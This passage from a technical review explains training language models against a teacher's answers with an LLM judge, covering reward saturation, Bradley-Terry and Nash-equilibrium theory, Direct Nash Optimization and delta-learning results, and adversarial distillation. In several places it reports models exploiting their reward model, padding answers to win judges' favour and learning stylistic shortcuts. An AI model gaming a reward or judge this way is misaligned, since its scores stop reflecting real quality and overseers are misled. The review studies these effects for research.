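As in Lei and colleagues' work, the student's own answers worked as references, and the strongest ones weren't the best choice. But the peak is far from a win rate of 50%, and the reference that should have given that rate produced the lowest score. Xu and colleagues attribute that score to the reference's uneven quality. A single random answer may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next, so the same reward doesn't mean the same thing for both. They attribute the decline after 30 samples to the reward model, whose highest scores become less reliable as it picks from more answers.

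The form of the reward probably matters too. Xu and colleagues rewarded the student with the judge's estimated probability of a win instead of a win-or-loss verdict. Two losing answers can get different rewards, such as 0.05 and 0.15, so the student can learn from the difference even if it never wins. A strong reference therefore does less harm than it would if every loss counted as 0.

Reflection AI got a similar benefit from five-level verdicts, which separate a narrow loss from a heavy one. Its researchers had also tried rewards based on the judge's raw preference values, but the judge didn't use the whole scale, so tiny differences in quality earned nearly the maximum reward.

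Even with five levels, references from weak models were saturated from the start of Reflection AI's training, and those from mid-sized models were saturated by the end. The company's first recipe peaked early and then collapsed as the student exploited the reward model. For the next version, the researchers switched to stronger references and stronger judges together, so the later improvement can't be credited to the references alone. For each prompt, they went through candidate answers in a fixed order and kept the first one that passed checks for factual errors and outdated information, rather than automatically using the strongest model's answer.

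Benchmarks that compare many models with one opponent have the same problem. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as the opponent on 750 prompts and checked how well comparisons with each one ranked the others. The strongest and weakest models made the worst opponents. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts couldn't separate the other models. Only 45% of comparisons against o3 distinguished between two models, compared with 61% against o3 Mini. Ranking finished models differs from training one, but both depend on answers of different quality getting different verdicts.

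### When the reference is too weak or too strong

A weak reference can be the right choice when its purpose is to keep the model from getting worse. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a judge compares each rollout with an answer from the original model to check that training for factual accuracy hasn't made the answers less helpful. It isn't a problem if this reward saturates, because it only has to fall when quality does.

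Researchers can also keep a strong reference and help the student beat it. When a group had no wins, Huang and colleagues gave the student its failed attempts with the judge's critiques and had it write new versions. If one of these beat GPT-4o's answer, it replaced a losing rollout, so the group provided a training signal. The Llama student averaged 50.2, up from 39.9 with the plain comparison reward, and the stronger Qwen student averaged 69.3, up from 67.0. The Llama student may have gained more because more of its groups had no wins. However, the method also trained both students to revise their answers, which may account for part of the improvement.

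## Does the teacher's level cap the student in principle?

The reward doesn't cap the student at the teacher's level. It depends only on which answer the judge prefers, so a student that already writes as well as its teacher can still earn more reward by writing answers the judge prefers to the teacher's. Training may not get the student that far, however.

### The objective and its solution

For each prompt *x*, training looks for the policy π that maximises

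$$P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi_{\text{teacher}} \mid x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

The first term is the chance that the judge prefers the student's answer to the teacher's. The second is the KL penalty, with β as its weight. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, analyse this objective for any fixed opponent. If the student could set the probability of every answer freely, the best policy would be

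$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,w(y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, and *w(y)* is the chance that *y* beats the teacher's answer, averaged over the answers the teacher could write. *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's starting probability is thus multiplied by a factor that grows with its chance of winning. This policy is the best one because the objective equals β log *Z(x)* minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*.

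Suppose the student can write three letters to the landlord:

| Letter | Starting probability | Chance of beating the teacher | Probability with β = 1 | Probability with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 20% | 62% | 3% |
| Decent | 25% | 50% | 30% | 19% |
| Excellent | 5% | 80% | 8% | 78% |

The student's win rate rises from 30.5% to 33.8% with a KL penalty weight of β = 1, and to 72.6% with β = 0.1. A heavy KL penalty can therefore keep a student below its teacher, but it does so by tying the student to its own starting model. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) points out that the solution to the penalized objective has the highest win rate of any policy that stays equally close to that starting model.

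*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the solution as a function of the judge's preferences, the opponent and the starting model. The teacher's answers affect the result only through *w(y)*.

### Copying the teacher wins half the time

A student that copied the teacher perfectly would win half the time, because both answers would come from the same distribution. The win rate can go as high as 100%, so a perfect copy still has room to improve.

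A student can beat its teacher by being more consistent, without writing anything the teacher couldn't. In an example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the teacher picks at random between two answers, one of which always beats the other. A student that always gives the better answer wins whenever the teacher gives the worse one, which is half the time. The rest of the time both give the same answer and the student wins half of those comparisons, so it wins 75% overall.

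Even a model trained only to copy another model's answers can beat it more than half the time if researchers select which answers to copy. Zhang and Ranganath consider a method that draws pairs of answers from one model, keeps the winner of each pair and trains a new model on the winners. If training succeeds, the new model's win rate against the original is 1/2 plus twice the variance of the answers' win probabilities. In the two-answer example, those probabilities are 75% and 25%, so the variance is 1/16 and the new model wins 62.5% of the time. If the judge liked all the answers equally, the variance would be zero and the new model would win half the time.

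Plain imitation has a fixed target. On-policy distillation in its usual form minimises the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, which reaches zero when the two are identical. Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, add a reward *r* to this objective. The best policy is then a tilted version of the teacher's:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

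If the teacher mentions the legal deadline in 60% of its letters, a perfect imitator also mentions it in 60%. Suppose letters that mention it earn a reward of 1, other letters earn 0, and β is 0.5. The tilted policy then mentions the deadline in 92% of its letters.

This formula has the same form as the solution for the win-rate objective, but it starts from the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's. The KL penalty is zero for the teacher itself, so the best policy must get at least as much reward as the teacher. By the same reasoning, the win-rate objective guarantees only that the best policy does at least as well as the student's starting model.

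The practical method of Yu, Liao and colleagues is further from this ideal than the formula suggests. Their teacher is the same model as the student with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution, and the method counts the teacher's answer as the winner of every pair. If the student's answers matched the teacher's in distribution, the preferred and rejected answers would have the same distribution too, and their effects would cancel out on average. Training could therefore settle at the teacher's level. A judge that sometimes prefers the student's answer would prevent this, provided it can tell better answers from worse ones.

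### The judge sets the direction and the reference sets the scale

Under the Bradley-Terry model, where only the difference in quality scores matters, a stronger reference lowers every rollout's chance of winning but never changes their order. It does change the spacing, as three letters with scores of 0, 1 and 2 show:

| Score of the reference | Letter scoring 0 | Letter scoring 1 | Letter scoring 2 |
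|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 12% |

The judge determines which letters training favours, and the reference determines how strongly. A weak reference mainly separates the worst letter from the rest, while a strong one mainly separates the best from the rest.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model and without a KL penalty, the same policy has the highest possible win rate against every fixed opponent. In this idealised case, a student would therefore have the same best policy whether it trained against a mediocre teacher's answers or an expert's. With a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between answers' win rates also matters, because it determines how large a penalty each improvement is worth.

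If the reward is the log-odds of winning instead of the chance of winning, the spacing between rewards doesn't depend on the reference either, because GRPO removes the reference's score when it subtracts the group's mean.

The fixed order of individual answers does not always extend to whole students. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes three answers whose strengths are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 9, so the best beats the worst 90% of the time. A steady student always gives the middle answer. An erratic one gives the best answer a third of the time and the worst answer otherwise. The erratic student has the higher average score, but the steady student wins 50.5% of the comparisons between them.

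The choice of teacher can also decide which of these students looks better. Against a teacher that always gives the worst answer, the steady student wins 67% of comparisons and the erratic one 63%. Against a teacher that always gives the best answer, the steady student wins 18% and the erratic one 23%. A strong teacher therefore favours a student that is occasionally excellent over one that is consistent. This matters for real students because the formula assumes that the probability of each answer can be adjusted independently, which a neural network can't do.

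### When the ranking depends on the opponent

If answers don't have a single quality score, the reference can also change the direction of training. Suppose letter A beats the teacher's letter 70% of the time and letter B beats it 60% of the time, but B beats A 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two figures would mean that B beats A only 39% of the time.

Training against the teacher alone selects A. If the two letters start out equally likely and β is 0.02, A ends up 148 times as likely as B, even though the judge would choose B in four out of five direct comparisons. This could happen if A avoids a fault found only in the teacher's letter, which would help it little against B.

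B beats both of the other letters, so these preferences don't form a circle. If the teacher's letter beat B, they would, and every letter would lose to one of the others. Circles can arise even when each reader is consistent. In another example from Munos and colleagues, one reader ranks three answers 3, 1, 2; another ranks them 2, 3, 1; and the last ranks them 1, 2, 3. Two of the three readers prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1.

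Language models that act as judges also produce such circles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers from three models at a time on AlpacaEval's instructions. Its verdicts contradicted one another on about 4% of instructions when the models differed widely in ability, and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21% to 23%, largely because of position bias. Both judges are now old, but the higher rate for closely matched models is relevant to training, because rollouts from one student are often very similar.

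Averaging over many instructions hides most of the contradictions. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no circles in GPT-4 Turbo's overall preferences among 20 models. But when they ranked the models by win rate against each opponent in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever opponent was used. Comparison with a fixed teacher may therefore push the student in the right general direction but still mislead it when the choices are close.

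### A policy that no rival beats

Game theory offers a different goal: a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every rival. Munos and colleagues define it as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

For each candidate policy π, the minimum gives its result against the rival π′ that does best against it. The maximum then selects the candidate with the best worst-case result. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither of two competing players can gain by switching policies.

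With the letters above, the equilibrium is to always write B, which wins 60% of the time against the teacher and 80% against A. With the three readers, every answer loses to another, so the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. That policy wins exactly half its comparisons against each answer. An equilibrium can score lower on a benchmark with a fixed opponent, since B beats the teacher less often than A does.

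To search for the equilibrium, researchers can replace the fixed opponent with the current student. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, show that this kind of training comes to rest only when

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,P(y \text{ beats } \pi)/\beta}$$

Here ∝ means "proportional to". The formula is the same as before, except that the opponent is now the student instead of the teacher. Because π now appears on both sides, training has to approach the solution gradually. Comparing a group's rollouts with one another also makes the student its own opponent.

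Mixing opponents may be enough to correct the student's direction. In the example with letters A and B, B has the higher win rate if more than a quarter of the comparisons are against A and the rest are against the teacher. This happens naturally if the student starts to write A often and some comparisons use its own answers as opponents.

Munos and colleagues tried several opponents when training a model to summarise Reddit posts. One student always faced its starting model, while another faced a blend of the starting model and its own current version. In the final test, the second student won 84% of its comparisons with the first. It also beat the starting model 98% of the time, compared with 94% for the first student. The first student was probably soon winning so often in training that it had little left to learn. If opponent-dependent preferences were the whole explanation, it should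 have beaten the starting model more often than the second student did. The final test also used a different judge from training, which may have contributed to the result.

Seeking an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the student overtakes its teacher. The theory behind Rosset and colleagues' method guarantees only that each round produces a policy that wins at least half its comparisons with the previous one. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, stress that this guarantee doesn't extend to a fixed teacher, and that the practical version of the method lacks even this guarantee. When a policy's results depend on its opponent, it may beat its earlier versions without beating the teacher.

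### What still limits the student

The formulas describe the best possible policy, and real training can fall well short of it. Zhang and Ranganath trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to beat its own starting version, using a judge whose verdicts counted as the truth. In theory, a smaller KL penalty, β, should always give a higher win rate. In one set of runs, β values of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave win rates of 45%, 68%, 66% and 65%. The first is below the 50% the model would have scored without this training. Across all their runs, the training loss, which measured how well the optimisation had succeeded, predicted the win rate better than the choice of reward or penalty did.

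Better optimisation would not help with differences the judge can't detect. If two answers have the same chance of winning, their probabilities get the same multiplier and their ratio never changes. A student could write legally sounder letters than its teacher and get no extra reward. The judge's random mistakes are less harmful in theory. If a quarter of the verdicts flip at random, the differences between win probabilities halve, which has the same effect as doubling β, but the answers stay in the same order. In practice the student has a limited number of rollouts to average out random errors, and these errors did great damage in Yu's moon-landing experiment. Consistent mistakes are worse because they change the order, and more rollouts don't correct them.

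The student also has to produce a good answer before the judge can reward it. Multiplying a starting probability of zero leaves it at zero, and very rare answers may never appear in training. Huang and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per prompt over the whole run. A letter that the student writes once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16. Imitation can teach the student a legal argument it would never produce on its own, but the comparison can't, because it doesn't show the student the teacher's text.

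This limit can move during training. A student that mentions the deadline in one letter out of ten can learn to mention it every time, on many kinds of prompts. Its typical letter is then better, and some of its later rollouts may contain improvements that it would almost never have produced at the start. How far this can continue depends partly on what a network of the student's size can represent.

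The signal also weakens once the student usually wins. Suppose one letter beats the teacher's 98% of the time and another beats it 99% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the second would beat the first in 67% of direct comparisons, a clear difference in quality. But with β = 0.1, training against the teacher raises the second letter's probability relative to the first by only 11%.

Rewarding the log-odds of winning would preserve that difference, but it would mean trusting the judge's most extreme verdicts. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe a case in which one answer wins all of a few comparisons with another. Its estimated chance of winning is then 100%, though the true chance might be only 80%. Its log-odds are infinite, so the best policy never gives the losing answer, however large β is. If the reward is the plain win probability, it stays between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty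 still constrains the policy.

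## Have students overtaken their teachers in practice?

On open-ended tasks, the best-documented student matched its teacher, with the teacher itself as the judge. Students have more clearly overtaken their teachers on tasks with checkable answers, but those teachers were small models, and some were no better than the student to begin with.

### Direct Nash Optimization

The main case is Direct Nash Optimization, the method Rosset and colleagues used in their experiment with GPT-4 Turbo. In each round, the judge rates five of the student's answers together with the teacher's stored answer, on a scale that goes up to 6. Each answer rated 5 or 6 is paired with every answer rated at least two points lower, or at least one point lower if the student wrote the better answer. The student then trains on these pairs with DPO, along with some pairs from earlier rounds to keep behaviors it had lost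 from returning. The next round uses new prompts.

Suppose the student's five letters to the landlord score 6, 4, 4, 3 and 2, and the teacher's scores 5. The best letter forms a pair with each of the other five, including the teacher's, and the teacher's also forms a pair with each of the two weakest. One of these seven pairs trains the student to prefer its own letter to the teacher's.

In the largest run, a seven-billion-parameter model went through six rounds with about 600,000 prompts, ten times as many as in the three-round run that ended at 25.0%. Its plain win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 7.0% to 34.4%, and its length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 33.1%. Rosset and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 7% to 33%, which mixes the plain starting rate with the length-controlled final rate. Despite the large improvement, the student still lost about two-thirds of its comparisons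 with the teacher.

The student did much better in the ratings during training. At the start of the last round of the three-round run, the judge rated the student's answers 5.25 on average and the teacher's 4.59. Yet after that round, the student won only a quarter of its test comparisons against the same teacher, with the same model as judge. A higher average rating from the judge is therefore weak evidence that a student has overtaken its teacher.

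Other tests showed smaller gains, and one showed a loss. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores answers to 80 questions on a 10-point scale, the largest run raised the model's score only from 6.88 to 6.97. In the three-round run, the average over six benchmarks with fixed answers rose from 65.2% to 67.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 63.5% to 54.2%.

### An independent study

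Tsai and colleagues published an independent test of the method in November 2026, but they ran the experiments in the second half of 2024, so the models are old. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 for three rounds on about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers and rated all the candidates. The table gives the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval and the average length of the answers in characters:

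| | Llama win rate | Llama length | Mistral win rate | Mistral length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 1,375 |
| After round 1 | 39.0% | 3,281 | 9.9% | 2,424 |
| After round 2 | 41.6% | 3,626 | 13.6% | 5,365 |
| After round 3 | 45.3% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 7,506 |

Without the correction for length, the final Llama student won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one. Its win rate was 48.3% with a standard error of 1.8 points, so the result is statistically indistinguishable from a draw. Mistral improved a lot but remained far behind.

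Llama's answers became about 70% longer, and Mistral's more than five times as long. About 5% of Llama's final answers reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. The rating instructions mentioned conciseness but did nothing else to control length. Rosset and colleagues had seen a similar jump in their three-round run. Their average answer grew from 162 words to 671 after the first round, then fell to 361. They considered the jump wasted training on a spurious signal.

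GPT-4o's ratings again favoured the student more than the direct comparisons did. Llama's answers began 1.58 points below the teacher's and were 0.26 points above them at the start of the last round. About a third of that change came from a fall in the teacher's average, from 4.86 to 4.26, even though GPT-4o had written those answers in advance. Each round used different prompts, and the later ones may have been harder. GPT-4o also rated the six answers together, so better answers from the student may have made the teacher's look worse.

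### Do the teacher's answers matter?

Tsai and colleagues also trained versions of the Llama student with parts of the method removed or changed. The win rates are against GPT-4o:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always preferred | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
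| Only pairs in which the teacher's answer won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |

Leaving out the teacher's answers lowered the score by 6.9 points after correction for length. Always preferring them lowered it by 8.7 points, and accepting only the teacher's wins lowered it by 5.9. Leaving out the pairs from earlier rounds lowered it by 9.9 points compared with a matching run. Varying the number of student answers per prompt from one to seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points.

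A likely reason is that always preferring the teacher's answer mislabels the cases where the student did better, and these become common. In the last round of the main Llama run, the student's answer was preferred in 7,602 pairs and the teacher's in 6,057. These counts overstate the student's success, because each teacher answer was compared with five student answers and the student needed only a one-point lead. Rosset and colleagues found the same order among the three ways of treating the teacher's answers, with length-controlled win rates of 22.6% for the full method, 21.6% with only the teacher's wins and 16.2% when the teacher's answer was always preferred.

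The losses that Tsai and colleagues measured are less certain than they look. Apart from the version that accepted only the teacher's wins, the plain win rates hardly differed, so most of the losses appear only after the correction for length. The full method also produced the longest answers, and nobody has checked that the correction works for answers that long. The researchers trained each version only once. A separate run with the same rating margin, but different scripts and a limit on training steps, reached only 37.7%, which is about as far below the full method as the changed versions were.

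GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent, and the judge in both training and the final test. Tsai and colleagues warn that part of the gain may therefore come from preference leakage, a judge's tendency to favour students trained on its own or a related model's output. They did not ask people to compare the answers.

Another of their runs is in some ways better evidence of overtaking. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct replaced GPT-4o as the judge during training, while GPT-4o still judged the test. Without length control, the 8B student's win rate against GPT-4o was 47.5%, compared with 39.9% for the 70B model. With length control, the student was slightly behind, at 40.1% to 41.4%. Against an older version of GPT-4, the student was ahead of the 70B model on both measures. A student therefore seems able to outscore the model that supplied its preferences, even when a different model judges the test. But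 the two Llama models were never compared directly, the student's answers were 70% longer, and the researchers had not recorded which model wrote the reference answers.

### Would copying the teacher have worked as well?

A student trained on comparisons may improve simply because it had access to a stronger model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) pointed out that many projects first trained a student to copy GPT-3.5 and then trained it on GPT-4's preferences. They asked what would happen if the student copied GPT-4 from the start.

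Two students trained on the same prompts. One copied GPT-4's answers to all of them, while the other copied GPT-3.5's answers to 10% and trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. Copying GPT-4 matched or beat the other method for every base model tested, and the same happened with Claude in place of GPT-4. This was surprising because the model that supplied the preferences also judged the test, which should have helped the student trained on them. Training on GPT-4's preferences after copying its answers added little or nothing.

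Sharma and colleagues illustrated a possible reason with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The teacher's typical answer was better than about 80% of them and the student's was better than about 40%. Training on comparisons among its own answers improved the student, but it ended below a student that copied the teacher, because its own attempts included almost no excellent answers. This explanation fits the comparisons that included GPT-3.5's answers better than those that included GPT-4's, where excellent answers were available. The base model also mattered. Llama 7B won 45.0% of its test comparisons after training on preferences between answers from its own pipeline, and 47.6% after training on preferences between answers from Mistral 7B's pipeline. Mistral 7B won 71.1% with answers from its own pipeline and 68.5% with answers from Llama's.

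Later experiments suggest that the result doesn't hold for every student. Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as both the model to copy and the source of preferences, which removed the mismatch that Sharma and colleagues had found. Copying still did far worse than three rounds of comparisons. Even DPO on a fixed set of preferences beat copying, by 18.2% to 8.0%. One difference is that this student had already been trained to follow instructions, so it may have had little left to learn from copying, while Sharma and colleagues started from models without such training. The 2026 study by Tsai and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because they didn't train a student to copy GPT-4o's answers.

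*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) provides more support for comparisons. Its main student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, had also already learned from strong models' answers. Training it to prefer a three-billion-parameter model's answers to those of weaker models improved its average score on 11 benchmarks, most of them with checkable answers, more than copying a 72-billion-parameter model did. Copying a strong model therefore seems hard to beat as a first step, but less useful for a student that has already done a lot of it.

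### Learning from weaker models

In that experiment, the student learned to prefer answers that were no better than its own. Geng and colleagues propose that the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the *delta*, can improve a student even when both answers are weak.

The first test used bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold sections per answer. After training to copy answers with three sections, it wrote 4.4. After DPO training to prefer answers with three sections to answers with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Comparisons can push a student far beyond the examples it sees, but the result may not be useful.

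The main experiment paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B with answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and always labelled the larger model's answer as better, without a judge. Training on these pairs raised the student's average from 57.2 to 63.4, above the 3B model's 57.5. A standard dataset, for which GPT-4o had chosen among answers from much stronger models, raised the student's average to 63.0.

On average, then, the student overtook the model whose answers it learned to prefer. However, the two had started almost level. The 3B model was ahead on seven of the 11 benchmarks before training:

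| Benchmark | Student before | 3B model | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended instructions) | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.1 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 90.5 | 84.4 |
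| HumanEval+ (programming, stricter tests) | 79.8 | 87.4 | 81.7 |

The student passed the 3B model on three of these. Its lead is clear on GSM8K, where answers can be checked. The other two results are weaker evidence, because a language model judges the answers on AlpacaEval and the lead on TruthfulQA is tiny. On MATH, where the 3B model had its largest lead, the student improved but stayed 20 points behind.

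In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller 3B model from the same family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, even though the preferred answers were no better than what it could already write. The gain was small, but it depended on labelling the stronger model's answers as better, since reversing the labels lowered the average to 63.2.

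Geng and colleagues also prove that the method can work for a simple classifier. Let α measure how closely a model's parameters point in the ideal direction, where 1 is perfect. The student is α₀, the stronger teacher $\alpha_c$ and the weaker one $\alpha_r$. With enough parameters and a suitable length of training, the student very probably improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N$$

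Here *N* measures how much the difference between the teachers would reinforce the student's existing errors. *N* is usually small in a model with many parameters, because the models' errors tend to be unrelated. The condition doesn't require either teacher to be better than the student.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the student improves. If the teachers differ by 0.2, the left side is 0.15 for a student with α₀ = 0.5, which classifies 67% of cases correctly. It falls to 0.038 at 86% accuracy and 0.004 at 95%. A student can therefore surpass both teachers, but the useful signal shrinks as the student's accuracy approaches 100%, so even a small overlap in errors can outweigh that signal.

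### When weak pairs help and when they fail

Researchers have since found similar gains in reasoning. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to prefer a 7B model's solutions to a 3B model's, without checking whether any were correct. Its mathematics improved about as much as it did with checked solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. Training it to copy the 7B model's solutions made it worse. *Olmo 3* (2025) similarly reports that copying answers from Qwen3-32B lowered the student's results, but learning to prefer them to answers from Qwen3-0.6B improved its mathematics and programming.

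It isn't clear what the students learn from such pairs. Lee, Zhou and colleagues also took pairs of solutions from a single 4B model and varied which ones were correct. Mathematics accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every version, even when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. The researchers suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters as well as the final answer.

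Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found much less benefit. When they trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on answers from many models, ranked by a judge, its average score on four automatically scored benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When they used answers from just two models and always preferred the larger model's, the average fell by 0.1 points across the pairs they tried.

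Their explanation is that the student can learn the two models' habits instead of what makes an answer good. Suppose the larger model uses a stylistic feature in a fraction $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a fraction $p_r$. Someone who looked only at that feature would identify the preferred answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a guess based only on headings will pick the preferred answer 75% of the time. The student can then reduce its training loss by writing more headings. More data from the same two models does not help, but using answers from more models, even without a judge, partly solved the problem for most students. Always preferring the teacher's answer to the student's creates the same shortcut, which may be another reason that version of Direct Nash Optimization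 did badly.

This failure does not always occur. When Geng and colleagues trained the larger OLMo 2 7B, pairs from two small Qwen models raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the standard data. But *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that pairs from two search models lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points. A difference in quality between two models therefore helps only if it outweighs their differences in style and the errors they would pass on.

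### Overtaking on checkable tasks

*Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 3B student outperformed a stronger teacher, Llama 3 8B, on a task with checkable answers. The teacher answered each question several times, and if more than 70% of its attempts agreed, their answer became the label. The student first trained to imitate solutions that matched the label, then trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward model built from these labels. No judge compared the student's answers with the teacher's.

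On GSM8K, the student reached 83.0% and its teacher 81.0%. A vote over several attempts is often more accurate than a single attempt, which may explain how the student could surpass the teacher by learning from the teacher's own answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of professional knowledge, the student led by only 0.1 points. On GSM8K problems altered to test whether the skill carried over, the student trailed the teacher, 64.2% to 68.2%. With Llama 3 70B as the teacher, the best student reached 82.6% on GSM8K and the teacher 93.2%.

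On-policy distillation, which rewards each token according to the teacher's probabilities, has produced lower ceilings. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) describes students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters learning from Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, without any reward for correct answers. The table shows each student's accuracy as a share of the teacher's, averaged over three benchmarks:

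| Student | Direct answers | Long reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 92% | 76% |
| 1.7B | 74% | 46% |
| 0.6B | 55% | 34% |

The long-reasoning students had first been trained in the format on short solutions from other sources. Training them on the teacher's own solutions instead gave similar shares.

The student's ability before training also limited how much it improved. In all 27 combinations of student, benchmark and training method, the trained student's accuracy in a single attempt stayed below the share of problems it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before training. That limit is generous, so staying below it is not very surprising. Stronger evidence is that training mostly made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, while problems it had never solved before training accounted for at most an eighth of the improvement.

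A reward for winning may have the same limit, since it also relies on the student's own attempts. But these experiments did not include such a reward, and the students' small size probably explains part of the gap between them and the teacher.

Small students that reasoned at length also stopped finishing their answers. The 0.6B student ended its reasoning in 58% of training answers at first, but in only 11% within ten steps. In answers that ran on, the teacher gave almost no probability to stopping at any point, so its feedback never encouraged the student to stop. A judge that reads whole answers can give a low score to one that never ends, but some of the Llama student's answers still ran to the length limit when GPT-4o rated them.

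## What changes when the judge is trained to recognise the teacher?

The judges so far were general-purpose models that already had some idea of what makes an answer good. Researchers can also train a judge, called a *discriminator*, on pairs of one teacher answer and one student answer, always labelling the teacher's as better. Nobody has to assess the answers to produce these labels, and the teacher only has to supply text. But the student is now rewarded for resembling the teacher, so training naturally leads it to imitate the teacher.

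### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced the best-known version, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score, *D*. For each pair, training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss

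$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(y_{\text{student}})\big)$$

If the teacher's letter to the landlord scores 2 and the student's scores 1, the predicted chance that the teacher's is better is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Widening the gap to 3 points cuts the loss to 0.05.

Both models start with a warm-up, in which the student learns to copy the teacher's answers and the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The models then take turns training. The student writes eight rollouts, and GRPO updates it using their scores as rewards. The discriminator then trains on eight pairs, each containing one of the rollouts and the same teacher answer.

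Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. To test a student, they had GPT-4o answer each question and then score its own answer and the student's out of 10. The result is the student's score as a percentage of the two scores combined, so 50 means a tie with GPT-4o. The teacher got 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Copying only | GAD |
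|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

This scale makes differences look small. If GPT-4o's answer gets an 8, a result of 50.6 means the student scored 8.2, and 52.1 means it scored 8.7. On three other sets of questions, copying lowered the largest student's average from 49.5 to 49.1, while GAD raised it to 51.0. Human evaluators also preferred GAD's answers to the copying students' in most comparisons. The copying student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student, yet scored lower, so GAD seems to teach something broader than phrasing.

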